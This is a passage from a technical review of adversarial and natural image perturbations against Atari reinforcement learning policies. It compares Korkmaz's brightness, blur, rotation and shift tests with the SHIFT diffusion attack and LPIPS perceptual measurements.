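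The edge is now softer, but the outer pixels have also changed. The dark side is darker than before and the bright side is brighter, an effect called ringing. Compressors usually treat each block separately, so seams can also appear between blocks. Korkmaz calls these seams blocking artifacts. She lists no compression level for her main comparison, which makes compression the hardest of the six changes to reproduce.

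Rotation turns the image around its central pixel. A point at distances (x, y) from the centre moves to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

When the image rotates by θ = 3°, a point 40 pixels to the right of the centre moves about 2.1 pixels vertically, and a point 10 pixels from the centre moves about half a pixel. A small rotation therefore acts much like a small shift near the edges of the screen and has little effect in the middle.

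The last change, the shift, moves the whole image by tᵢ pixels horizontally and tⱼ vertically, so that ŝ(i, j) = s(i − tᵢ, j − tⱼ). With a shift of (2, 1), a ball at (30, 40) moves to (32, 41) and a paddle at (70, 40) moves to (72, 41), so they are still 40 pixels apart.

### Choosing the settings

Korkmaz applies one setting to every frame of a game, but the settings differ between games:

| Game | Brightness and contrast (α, β) | Perspective: largest corner movement | Median blur window | Rotation | Shift (tᵢ, tⱼ) |
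|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BankHeist | 1.2, 40 | 1 | 5 × 5 | 1.4° | 1, 1 |
| James Bond | 0.9, 20 | 1 | 3 × 3 | 1.6° | 0, 1 |
| Pong | 1.7, 40 | 3 | 3 × 3 | 3° | 2, 1 |
| River Raid | 2.4, −275 | 2 | 5 × 5 | 1.8° | 1, 2 |
| TimePilot | 2.4, −260 | 3 | 5 × 5 | 5° | 2, 2 |

She explains her choice of these values only by saying that she kept the changes "as simple as possible" and shifted the image by as few pixels as possible. She doesn't explain why BankHeist gets a rotation of 1.4° and River Raid one of 1.8°, or what effect a shift had to have to count as large enough. The differences might reflect the graphics of each game or how the policies scored.

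If a tester raised the rotation angle step by step until the score collapsed, she would be running a black-box search. For example, she could play ten games each at 1.0°, 1.2° and 1.4° and keep the first angle at which the score collapses. This needs no network weights or gradients, but it does use the policy, because the policy's scores determine which angle she keeps. The resulting rotation would still meet the wording of the stricter definition, since it takes only the image as input, but the chosen angle would contain information about the tested policy.

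Such a search would barely weaken the claim that policies are easy to break, because thirty games of trial and error take much less computation than an attack that calculates ten gradients at every frame. It would weaken the claim about ordinary faults more, because the angle of a badly mounted camera isn't chosen to do the most harm. Testing a single chosen angle doesn't measure how likely an accidental one is to cause a failure.

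Korkmaz reuses the settings in the table to test defended policies, and notes that she did not optimise them against those policies. She also varies the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression over ranges for both standard-trained and defended policies. Testing over ranges is the better guide to accidental faults because it shows whether a policy fails at many settings or only a few. A stricter test would be to choose the settings using one trained policy, then apply them to others trained separately on the same game. This would also be closer to her definition, which requires a fixed change to harm a whole set of policies.

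### How common the weak directions are, and what a norm test misses

Korkmaz treats the success of such simple changes as evidence that high-sensitivity directions are abundant. This is plausible because, if only a few directions could damage a policy, a change made without looking at the policy would be unlikely to hit one, and several unrelated changes would be even less likely to do so across many games.

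However, her six changes are structured edits that alter the edges of objects or the brightness of the whole screen, not a random sample of directions, and she doesn't report whether she tried others that did no harm. The Hopper tests showed that random noise within a small budget usually does much less damage than an attack, so harmful directions can't be common among all small pixel changes. Her evidence supports the narrower conclusion that harmful directions are easy to find among simple edits that look minor to a person but may change pixel values a lot.

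To show that these edits differ from adversarial perturbations, Korkmaz compares their spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies, and F(u, v) gives the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v. She adds up the energy at each level f:

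E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², over all u and v with max{u, v} = f

In River Raid, the adversarial perturbations added energy at high frequencies, while compression removed it. Brightness, contrast and perspective changes reduced energy at low frequencies. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary changes cover a wider range of frequencies than adversarial ones, and that defences built around high-frequency perturbations leave other frequencies untested.

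The spectrum can't explain every failure. The row of pixels 50, 50, 200, 200, 50, 50 has the same energy at every frequency as its shifted copy, 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 50. A shift changes where the waves line up, which E(f) doesn't measure. For a full game screen, the energies differ only because of what enters and leaves at the borders, yet the policy lost every point when the Pong screen was shifted.

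A norm budget doesn't exclude low frequencies either. Brightening every pixel equally is the lowest-frequency change possible, and a budget of 1/255 allows brightening by one level but not by 40. Most of Korkmaz's changes therefore fall outside a norm-bounded test because their pixel differences are too large, whatever their frequency.

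## The case that changes of meaning are the greater threat

Sun and colleagues argue that a clean, believable image of the wrong situation, such as an empty crosswalk when a pedestrian is standing on it, is more dangerous than pixel noise or a change in brightness. They reason that noise and brightness changes leave the facts that matter for the decision in the image, so a program that cleans up images can recover them. For example, brightening the Pong screen by 40 grey levels doesn't move the ball relative to the paddles.

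### What a denoiser can recover

Two of the four researchers had earlier built a defence on this weakness. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, observed that adding noise to every pixel of an Atari screen nearly always produces an image that the game could never display. Their agent, DP-DQN, cleans its input with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise by practising on clean screens with noise added. The agent uses it to make several guesses at the true screen, then chooses the action with the best worst-case value:

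action = argmaxₐ min over m in M of Q(m, a)

M is the set of guesses. Suppose "up" is worth 0.9 on one guess and 0.2 on another, while "down" is worth 0.5 and 0.4. The agent goes down because the lowest value for "down", 0.4, is higher than the lowest value for "up", 0.2.

In Pong, a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255 reduced SA-DQN's score to −20.8, while two versions of DP-DQN, both trained for a budget of only 1/255, scored 18.3 and 19.7. Most of DP-DQN's robustness came from its denoiser. Under PA-AD, a stronger, learned attack with the same budget, an ordinary DQN with only the denoiser scored 18.8, choosing actions cautiously without the denoiser scored −21, and combining the two scored 19.3.

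The argument applies more to raw images than to other observations. Sun and Zheng also tested a navigation task, Gridworld, whose observations are structured data. A slightly wrong position is still a possible position, so bounded noise often changes the meaning of these observations. They suspect this is why SA-DQN did badly in Gridworld.

Research on image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that denoising makes small noise harmless. *ADBM* (2024) reports that earlier tests of diffusion-based cleaning were insufficient because the attacks didn't compute the full gradient or used too few steps or samples. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that computed gradients through the whole cleaning process reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy of a weakened, nine-step version of such a defence to 14.1%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that cleaning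 more often smooths a perturbation than restores the original response. An attacker who designs noise to survive the cleaning might therefore do better against DP-DQN than the attacks used to score it.

### Four properties of a false image

Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead, so it should brake. Sun and colleagues call a state valid if some policy could reach it in the environment. They use valid states to define four properties of a false image.

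An image s̃ is realistic if its ℓ2 distance to the nearest valid state is at most δ₁. A clean picture of the street with an empty crosswalk is realistic by this definition, while adding heavy speckle to the true picture makes it unrealistic.

An image is semantics-changing if its nearest valid state differs from the true state. The image of the empty crosswalk qualifies because its nearest valid state has no pedestrian, while the true state has one. The nearest valid state to the speckled image is probably still the true state.

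An image is history-aligned only if its nearest valid state has a nonzero probability of following the last few images the agent saw. An image of an empty crosswalk is not history-aligned if the previous image showed a pedestrian halfway across, because the pedestrian could not have left the crosswalk between frames.

The last property, trajectory faithfulness, compares recent observations with the truth:

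Σ ‖oᵢ − sᵢ‖₂ ≤ δ₂

Here oᵢ is what the agent saw, sᵢ is the true state, and the sum covers the last k steps. Erasing one pedestrian changes a small part of each image and can stay within the limit, while showing the road beyond the crosswalk changes almost the whole image.

The second definition is broader than its name suggests. Changing the colour of a parked car would count, although it doesn't affect whether to brake. The definition may also cover the two-pixel Pong shift, which Sun and colleagues say leaves the meaning intact. Pong's paddles only move vertically, so no valid screen has a paddle two columns out of place. The nearest valid screen would probably return the paddle to its own column but leave the ball where the shift put it, changing the horizontal gap between them by two pixels. The shift would then change the meaning under the formal definition. The claim that the meaning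 stays intact is based on the informal observation that everything on the screen moved together.

Some ordinary changes also remove information, as when median blur erases a small ball. Whether a simple transformation preserves the meaning therefore depends on its setting and the game.

### How SHIFT makes a false image

SHIFT, the attack that Sun and colleagues propose, has three main parts. The first is a diffusion model, trained on undisturbed play, that generates a plausible next image from the recent history. On its own, it would produce something close to the true next image. The second part steers the generated image s̃ to lower Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action that the policy π chooses when it sees s̃. In the street example, this favours images that make the car drive on. Steering can make an image look unnatural, so the third part, an autoencoder, counteracts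 this. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds images, and one trained only on clean images rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly, so the attack can use the rebuilding error to measure realism.

The attack has two versions, which use different histories. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes details, such as removing the pedestrian or, in the road-crossing game Freeway, adding a car that makes the player wait. SHIFT-I starts from the false images the agent has already seen and continues that false sequence, in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. SHIFT-I also leaves the agent's latest action out of the history, so the next image can show the result of a different action. An agent that compared its actions with what it saw next might notice the mismatch.

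Sun and colleagues call SHIFT "policy-agnostic" because an attacker can use the same diffusion model against many policies without retraining it. The attacker still needs access to the policy, its defences, the true state at every step, a clean copy of the environment and the victim's value function. Sun and colleagues also set the steering strength separately for each game and sometimes for each defence. In Pong, for example, they used 3.5 against the plain DQN and the diffusion-based defences, and 2 against the others.

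Generating one image takes about 0.2 seconds on their workstation, ten times as long as PGD takes. They consider this fast enough for real-time attacks, though a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in that time.

### What SHIFT does to defended agents

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT on four Atari games, on the shooting game Doom and on the driving simulator AirSim. The table gives average scores over ten runs with an attack at every step. Each cell shows the score for SHIFT-O, then the score for SHIFT-I. DMBP is another diffusion-based defence, which uses recent observations to reconstruct the true state.

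| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | −354.0 / −318.0 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | −375.0 / −337.0 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | −335.0 / −336.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | −116.4 / −303.0 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | −184.8 / −302.0 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

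DP-DQN's scores in Pong are the strongest evidence for their view. The agent kept nearly all its points under noise of up to fifteen grey levels per pixel, but lost almost every point under SHIFT. SA-DQN, whose Pong score PGD at 1/255 didn't lower, also lost nearly every point under SHIFT, and in AirSim it scored less than a seventh of what an unattacked DQN did. A Pong policy trained with PPO rather than DQN and defended with DMBP scored 20.8 under PGD at 1/255, but −12.3 under SHIFT-O and −20.0 under SHIFT-I.

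The Freeway scores need a different baseline, because 34.1 is the score of an undefended DQN. Sun and Zheng measured DP-DQN at 28.8 to 31.2 without an attack, depending on the version. Relative to that range, SHIFT-O lowers DP-DQN's score by roughly a quarter to a third, and SHIFT-I lowers it by about two thirds.

Sun and Zheng also found that a Freeway agent that always moves forward, whatever is on the screen, scores about 21. DP-DQN's 21.8 under SHIFT-O is therefore about what it could score by ignoring the screen. Its 10.6 under SHIFT-I is far worse, so the false images are actively misleading it.

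SHIFT-O is much weaker when it attacks only a quarter of the steps, even though it picks the steps where the gap between the best and worst actions is largest. DP-DQN then scores 28.0 in Freeway and 64.0 in Doom. SHIFT-I still reduces it to 7.4 and −252.0, but the comparison is uneven because SHIFT-O shows the agent the true image between attacks, while SHIFT-I keeps generating false ones without steering them. The Doom averages are also uncertain, since DP-DQN's average of −116.4 has a standard deviation of 173.2.

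These scores show that SHIFT defeats the defences, but not that changed meaning is the reason. Sun and colleagues measure lost reward, changed actions, realism and similarity to other images. They don't count how often an important object had moved, appeared or vanished. Their example images show that this happens, and it would explain why denoising fails. But SHIFT also calculates its steering from the victim's network, so some of its power might come from fine adversarial detail that the denoiser treats as part of a clean image. One way to separate these explanations would be to edit the important object by hand, without using the policy, and measure the lost reward.

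### Whether an attack must give up one property

Sun and colleagues describe a "fundamental trilemma", in which current attacks achieve only two of three properties:

| Attack | Changes meaning | Fits the observed history | Stays close to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small norm-bounded noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simple image transformations | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
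| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

This is an observation about existing attacks. Sun and colleagues do not prove that the three properties conflict, and they call finding an attack that better satisfies all three an open problem. Their measurements only weakly support the trade-off. They tested how well images fit the history using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the next. In Freeway, SHIFT-O scored 0.89 and the best attacks 0.80 (in thousandths), a difference well within the reported variation of 0.2 to 0.3.

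The definitions allow all three properties to hold at once in some situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the attacker erases them from every image in which they would appear. The agent never saw the pedestrian, so nobody vanishes from its view, and an empty crosswalk is a possible continuation of what it saw. The rest of the street is accurate, but the images omit the only reason for the car to brake.

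Any change of meaning contradicts the agent's history if the agent has seen only accurate images and those images, together with its actions, allow just one next state. An attacker can avoid the contradiction by exploiting chance or hidden objects, as with the van, or by deceiving the agent from the start.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, had already worked out a more demanding version of history alignment. Their attacker minimises the victim's reward subject to

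KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

where ρ is the probability distribution of everything the victim sees and does without an attack, and ρ_ν is the distribution under attack. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical. At zero, no statistical test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

They use a one-step game to show how keeping the frequencies of observed states right weakens an attack. The game starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and the victim must choose an action to suit the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the average return from 1 to 0, but the victim sees A twice as often as it should. To keep the frequencies right, the attacker can always report B when the state is A, but can report A only half the time when the state is B. The victim's average return is then 1/6.

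SHIFT only requires each image to be possible given the previous ones. If a car never sees anyone on a busy crosswalk, its images might pass that test on every trip, but after a thousand trips the missing pedestrians would reveal the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues would count that as detectable. However, they tested their attacks only on control tasks with at most 17 numbers per observation, and Sun and colleagues say the method doesn't scale to images.

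### The price of so much access

Korkmaz's side can reply that SHIFT requires the true state in real time and the victim's value function, while a crooked camera requires neither. An attacker who can replace a car's camera feed, and who knows the real scene and the car's software, may have easier ways to cause a crash. Judged by likelihood, ordinary image changes seem the greater threat, at least until someone shows that SHIFT works with much less access.

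Researchers who defend against norm-bounded attacks can't easily object that these attacks use the policy's network and the true image, because their own worst-case attacks do too. They can object that nobody knows how to check a policy against every realistic image. Unlike the set of images within a norm budget, the set of valid driving scenes is unknown, and Sun and colleagues themselves use an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a stand-in for it.

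A policy that fails under SHIFT by driving on when it sees an empty crosswalk has still chosen well for the image it received. The same difficulty arises in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, where the current observation need not reveal anything about the true state. Training on single images can't teach a policy to brake for a pedestrian the image doesn't show. The policy would need other evidence, such as its memory of earlier images or a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control.

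## Which perturbations cost the policy more reward

An empty crosswalk, a shifted screen and a pattern of one-level pixel changes can each make a policy fail. Ranking them by lost reward requires testing them on the same policy in the same game. Korkmaz did this for ordinary image changes and one adversarial attack, and her results are the main evidence that ordinary changes reduce a policy's reward at least as much as adversarial ones do.

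### Korkmaz's comparison in five games

Korkmaz compared her six ordinary changes with the Carlini–Wagner attack on standard-trained policies. The table gives the average impact over ten runs, where a higher impact means a larger loss of reward.

| Perturbation | BankHeist | James Bond | Pong | River Raid | TimePilot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.995 | 0.928 | 0.567 |
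| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.663 |
| Perspective | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.624 |
| Median blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.589 |
| Rotation | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.581 |
| Shift | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.623 |
| Compression | 0.980 | 0.884 | 0.962 | 0.803 | 0.578 |

The natural perturbation has a higher average impact than the adversarial one in 24 of the 30 comparisons. This is true of all six natural perturbations in James Bond and TimePilot, five in River Raid, four in Pong and three in BankHeist.

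Averaged over all five games, the ordinary changes have an impact of 0.86 and the attack 0.78. Most of this gap comes from James Bond, and without that game the averages are 0.88 and 0.87. Pong and BankHeist contribute little to the ranking, because every perturbation in those games removes at least 96% of the achievable score.

Korkmaz concludes that natural perturbations cause "similar or higher degradation" compared with adversarial ones, and "similar" fits four of the five games. Similar degradation is still striking for changes as simple as a 1.4° rotation. The stronger claim, that natural perturbations do more damage, depends heavily on one game.

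### How firm the differences are

The raw scores give a better idea of the uncertainty. Lower scores mean more damage, and the figure after each ± is the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average score.

| Perturbation | BankHeist | James Bond | Pong | River Raid | TimePilot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carlini–Wagner | 15 ± 2.5 | 285 ± 25 | −20.8 ± 0.2 | 1,168 ± 141 | 4,090 ± 348 |
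| Brightness and contrast | 17 ± 1.7 | 45 ± 7 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | 744 ± 77 | 3,180 ± 711 |
| Perspective | 1 ± 0.9 | 75 ± 13 | −20.9 ± 0.1 | 486 ± 29 | 3,550 ± 435 |
| Median blur | 18 ± 3.4 | 190 ± 33 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | 820 ± 72 | 3,880 ± 329 |
| Rotation | 2 ± 1.3 | 190 ± 27 | −20.6 ± 0.2 | 873 ± 202 | 3,150 ± 483 |
| Shift | 13 ± 1.4 | 70 ± 20 | −21.0 ± 0.0 | 988 ± 89 | 3,560 ± 438 |
| Compression | 17 ± 3.5 | 60 ± 18 | −19.4 ± 0.4 | 2,589 ± 390 | 3,980 ± 594 |

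Korkmaz reports errors for both the impacts and the raw scores, and the two sets of errors are inconsistent. In James Bond, she gives the attack an impact of 0.451 ± 0.231 and brightness and contrast an impact of 0.913 ± 0.047, so the difference is about twice its uncertainty. The raw scores are 285 ± 25 under the attack and 45 ± 7 under brightness and contrast, so that difference is about nine times its uncertainty.

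She calls both sets standard errors, but impact is just the score on a different scale, so its error should shrink in the same proportion. In Pong, where the scale is 42 points long, the attack's score error of 0.189 should become 0.0045. She lists 0.014, about three times as much. Most of the Pong and River Raid results show the same factor, which is close to √10, the ratio between a standard deviation and a standard error over ten runs. The impact errors are therefore probably standard deviations, which describe how much single runs vary. (In James Bond the factor runs from three to nearly five, so something else may have entered as well.)

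If the raw-score errors are the right ones, 13 of the 30 differences exceed two standard errors. Ordinary changes do more damage than the attack in 11 of these: all six in James Bond, three in River Raid and two in BankHeist. The two in BankHeist hardly matter, because the policy scores 15 points under attack and 1 or 2 under the ordinary changes, while the undisturbed policy seems to score about 850. The attack does more damage in the other two, which are both comparisons with compression. In River Raid the policy scores 2,589 points under compression and 1,168 under attack, and in Pong compression leaves it slightly better off.

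The remaining 17 comparisons are too close to call, including every one in TimePilot. The 11 wins are not fully independent, because all six in James Bond use the same attack average of 285. If the attack was unusually weak in that game, all six wins have the same cause. One of the River Raid wins comes from the harsh brightness setting that may turn much of the screen black.

Two entries appear to contain errors. The other TimePilot results imply an undisturbed score of about 9,440, so rotation's impact of 0.581 would correspond to a score near 3,950, not the listed 3,150. In River Raid, compression's raw score implies an impact of about 0.83, not the listed 0.803. Neither correction would change which perturbation did more damage.

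In TimePilot, all seven averages lie between 3,150 and 4,090, even though the perturbations have little in common. A policy that gets no useful information from the screen may still earn a few thousand points by flying around and shooting. If so, an impact of 0.6 could already indicate such a policy, and the small differences above 0.6 would be mostly chance.

### A second test, in Pong and Freeway

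Sun and colleagues tried four of Korkmaz's changes on an undefended DQN. They used Pong and Freeway, a game her comparison doesn't include.

| Change | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 21.0 | 34.1 |
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 23 |
| Blur | −21 | 18 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | 26.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | 26 |

In Pong, Sun and colleagues used a smaller rotation and a smaller shift than Korkmaz and still produced nearly the same collapse in reward. It is therefore very unlikely that the collapse came from fitting the settings to one particular policy.

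In Freeway the policy keeps between 53% and 78% of its score under perturbation. These figures need some care because seven of the eight perturbed scores have a reported error of exactly zero, including Freeway scores far from any limit on the score. Either the games played out identically each time or the errors don't reflect several runs.

The Freeway losses are also larger than they first appear, because always moving forward already earns about 21 points and seeing the traffic adds only about 13. Rotation removes 7.5 of those 13 points, and the shift removes 8. Changing brightness and contrast removes 11, which leaves the policy scoring only a little more than it would by always moving forward. Blur lowers its score to slightly below that baseline.

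Adversarial attacks reduce the score much more than ordinary changes do. In Sun and colleagues' tests, SHIFT-O cut an undefended DQN's score to 1.2, while the ordinary changes left it with 18 to 26.6 points. In Li and colleagues' tests, PGD at 1/255 cut a standard DQN's Freeway score to 0. The Freeway figures from the two studies are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different DQNs, and undisturbed BankHeist scores of 1,317 and 680 show that the agents or their set-ups differed considerably.

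To bring a Freeway score near 0, an attacker has to keep making the policy stop or turn back, because a policy that only loses sight of the traffic can still cross the road by pressing forward. In Pong, a paddle that ignores the ball loses nearly every point. Blinding the policy and steering it therefore lead to similar scores in Pong but very different scores in Freeway. Many of Korkmaz's near-ties may come from games in which blinding a policy is enough to ruin its score.

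### An attack that minimises distance, not reward

The contrast between James Bond and Freeway also raises the question of whether Carlini–Wagner is the right attack to represent adversarial perturbations. It searches for the smallest change to the image that makes the policy prefer another action, and taking that action often reduces the reward only slightly.

Suppose a policy assigns values of 1.00 to "fire", 0.98 to "jump" and 0.20 to "stand still". If the network is linear and the absolute values of the pixel weights for the gap between "fire" and each other action add up to 250, a change of 0.02/250 = 0.00008 per pixel is enough to make the policy choose "jump". Making it choose "stand still" takes 0.80/250 = 0.0032 per pixel, which is less than one grey level. An attack that searches for the smallest change stops at "jump" and lowers the value of the chosen action by 0.02. An attack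 that searches for the worst action within one grey level reaches "stand still" and lowers it by 0.80, forty times as much.

Whether this happened in James Bond depends on how the policy valued its actions there, which Korkmaz doesn't report. Her list of settings also omits the attack's budget. An impact of 0.451 might be the most any attack could achieve, or it might come from many harmless changes of action.

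The choice of attack can greatly change how much reward a policy loses. Li and colleagues attacked an undefended policy that controls Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, using numerical measurements instead of images. The policy scored 4,622 when undisturbed. It scored 4,507 under MAD, an attack that makes the policy's behaviour differ as much as possible from normal, and 336 under PA-AD, which trains an adversary to choose the most damaging direction. Both attacks had the same budget, so testing only MAD would have shown a 2% loss when a 93% loss was possible.

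The gap isn't always so wide. On another robot, HalfCheetah, MAD alone cut the score from 5,048 to 918. PGD doesn't target reward either, yet it removes all of it in Freeway. Attacks that only try to change the policy's action can therefore greatly reduce reward, but when one has a weak effect, that is little evidence of how much damage a better attack would do.

Korkmaz's natural perturbations aren't designed to minimize reward, and neither is the adversarial attack she compares them with. But she tried six natural perturbations against one attack, and she may have chosen the natural perturbations' settings after seeing how the policies scored. A fair comparison would allow the same amount of search for both kinds of perturbation, or no search for either.

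### Losses outside Atari

Tests on more realistic tasks also show that ordinary faults can substantially reduce reward, though the size of the loss varies widely. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) describes a test with seven kinds of image degradation, in which the fault can change within a single episode. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that learns to predict its environment, earned an average return across eight tasks of 769 on clean images and 562 on degraded ones. This 27% loss is much smaller than the collapse in Pong.

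The same work includes a test on a real robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. On two tasks, placing a cube in a blue box and a cup on a coaster, the robot succeeded every time with clean images. Motion blur, or low light with added noise, reduced its success rate to at most 10%. When a program trained to repair the images processed them first, the rate rose to between 75% and 95%. The corrupted images evidently still contained much of the necessary information, but the policy had failed to use it.

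Kang, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN*, studied agents that follow written directions through a building. The agents are large transformer models that combine language with a record of what they have seen, unlike standard reinforcement learning agents such as the Atari players. They take in 36 views of their surroundings at each step. Kang and colleagues reduced the computation by skipping views that seemed unimportant, shortening the processing of some views, and reusing earlier results. Under ordinary visual faults, such as changes in lighting, the modified agents lost 7–10% more performance than the originals. The skipped views may have helped when the others were poor, but the other two changes may also have contributed to the loss.

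These figures cover only ordinary faults, so they don't help rank the two kinds of perturbation. Given these figures, though, Pong is probably not typical. The reward lost depends on how severe the fault is, how long it lasts, and whether the task allows the policy to recover.

### A test that would settle the ranking

A decisive experiment would apply both kinds of perturbation to the same undefended policies, in games where they could lead to clearly different scores. Freeway, James Bond and TimePilot are better choices than Pong, and a driving simulator would show whether the ranking holds outside Atari. Each game would need perhaps ten separately trained policies, so that the result didn't depend on a single network.

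The scores would be easier to interpret alongside two baselines, a policy that picks actions at random and the trained policy given a blank screen. These baselines would help show how much of a loss comes from missing information, and a score well below both would suggest that the perturbation was steering the policy toward bad actions.

The adversarial attacks should include Carlini–Wagner, PGD and an attack trained to lower reward, such as PA-AD, each at several perturbation budgets. For natural perturbations, researchers should estimate the harm from accidents by drawing settings at random from a realistic range. They should also search for the worst setting on half of the policies and test it on the other half.

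The starting situations and fault timing could follow *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026), which tests every method from the same 20 starting situations in each task and condition. The fault begins at a random point between 30% and 70% of the length of an undisturbed run. Using the same starts keeps easier ones from skewing the comparison between perturbations, and introducing the fault late shows how quickly a policy that was doing well begins to fail.

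Ten runs would not be enough in the noisier games. In TimePilot, the shift and the Carlini–Wagner attack differ by 530 points, slightly less than the standard error of that difference. If the variation between runs stayed the same, researchers would need about a hundred runs of each for a true difference of that size to equal three standard errors.

Korkmaz's ranking would be much better supported if the worst ordinary settings still reduced the held-out policies' reward more than PA-AD did. If those settings reduced reward more than Carlini–Wagner but not more than PA-AD, the James Bond result would be better evidence about the Carlini–Wagner attack than about ordinary image changes. The Freeway scores make this second outcome more likely, at least in games where a policy can earn points with little visual information.

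## Which perturbations are harder to notice

Besides comparing lost reward, Korkmaz argues that ordinary image changes leave the screen looking closer to the original than an adversarial attack does. She also calls these changes "visually imperceptible", which is a stronger claim, because a change can look smaller than an attack and still be obvious. Her main evidence for both claims is LPIPS, an image distance computed with a neural network, which she averages over each game.

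### How LPIPS compares two images

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed LPIPS because pixel distances match human judgement poorly. Blurring a photograph, for example, makes a large visible difference but a small one in the ℓ2 norm. LPIPS works as follows:

1. Run both images through a network trained on photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG.
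2. Record the activations at several layers. Each position in a layer has one activation per channel, and each channel responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle.
3. Scale the list of activations at each position to length 1.
4. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel by a weight, and add up the squares.
5. Average over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

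In symbols:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l 1/(H_l · W_l) · Σ_(i, j) ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l(i, j) − ŷ₀_l(i, j)) ‖²

H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l, ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled activations for the two images, w_l holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

LPIPS can understate a change that strengthens every response in the same proportion, as raising the contrast roughly does, because it scales the activations at each position to unit length before comparing them. Suppose a position has two channels, with activations 3 and 4 in the original image. If the change doubles both, to 6 and 8, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) for both images and the distance is 0. If the change instead swaps them, to 4 and 3, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 the squared difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

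### What the human judgements cover

Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements on colour image patches of 64 by 64 pixels, mostly cut from photographs. For each judgement, a person saw a patch and two altered versions, and chose the version closer to the original. The calibrated form of LPIPS learns its channel weights from such choices.

The choices show which of two changes looks smaller, but not whether anyone would notice either. A separate test came closer to measuring this by showing people a patch and a distorted copy for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asking whether they were the same. Metrics that did well on one test usually did well on the other (correlation 0.928). But the researchers used this test to check how well each metric ordered the pairs, and they set no LPIPS value below which a change counts as invisible.

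Even the ordering of LPIPS values is only moderately reliable. Before calibration, three standard networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the ℓ2 distance and 50% for random guessing. People matched one another's choices 73.9% of the time. A metric could exceed that by always picking the version most people prefer. If four people in five prefer one version, a metric that picks it scores 80%, while a person scores 68% on average. A large gap between two LPIPS values is therefore fair evidence about which image looks closer, but a small gap is weak evidence.

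The human judgements behind LPIPS cover most of Korkmaz's ordinary changes, since the distortions included brightness, contrast, blur, shifts, warps and JPEG compression. The distortions also included random noise, but no adversarial perturbations. This could matter because LPIPS measures differences in a neural network's responses. A pattern computed to disturb one network may disturb another more than it disturbs a person, in which case LPIPS would overstate how noticeable the attack is.

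*Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) notes that LPIPS has several configurations. Korkmaz doesn't say which one she used, so her values may not be on the same scale as those from other laboratories.

### Small grey frames

Unlike a typical photograph, the game frame a policy receives is grey and only 84 pixels wide, with flat backgrounds and objects that may be a few pixels across. Whether people notice a change also depends on how large the frame appears. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* shows that people's perception of texture varies with its scale. A one-pixel shift may be obvious when the frame fills a monitor and invisible when it is a thumbnail, but LPIPS gives the same score in both cases if it is computed from the same 84 by 84 pixels.

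Averaging over positions causes a different problem by understating changes confined to a small area. In a layer with 20 by 20 positions, if erasing the ball changes four of them by 0.5 each, this adds 4 × 0.5/400 = 0.005 to the distance. Faint noise that changes all 400 positions by 0.02 adds 0.02, four times as much, although a player would surely notice the missing ball first.

Measurements by Sun and colleagues in Freeway fit this pattern. SHIFT-O, which can insert a car that isn't there, had an average LPIPS distance of 0.0008, compared with 0.0018 for PGD noise of at most one grey level per pixel. LPIPS measures how much the whole picture differs, and a single car is a small part of it.

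### Korkmaz's measurements

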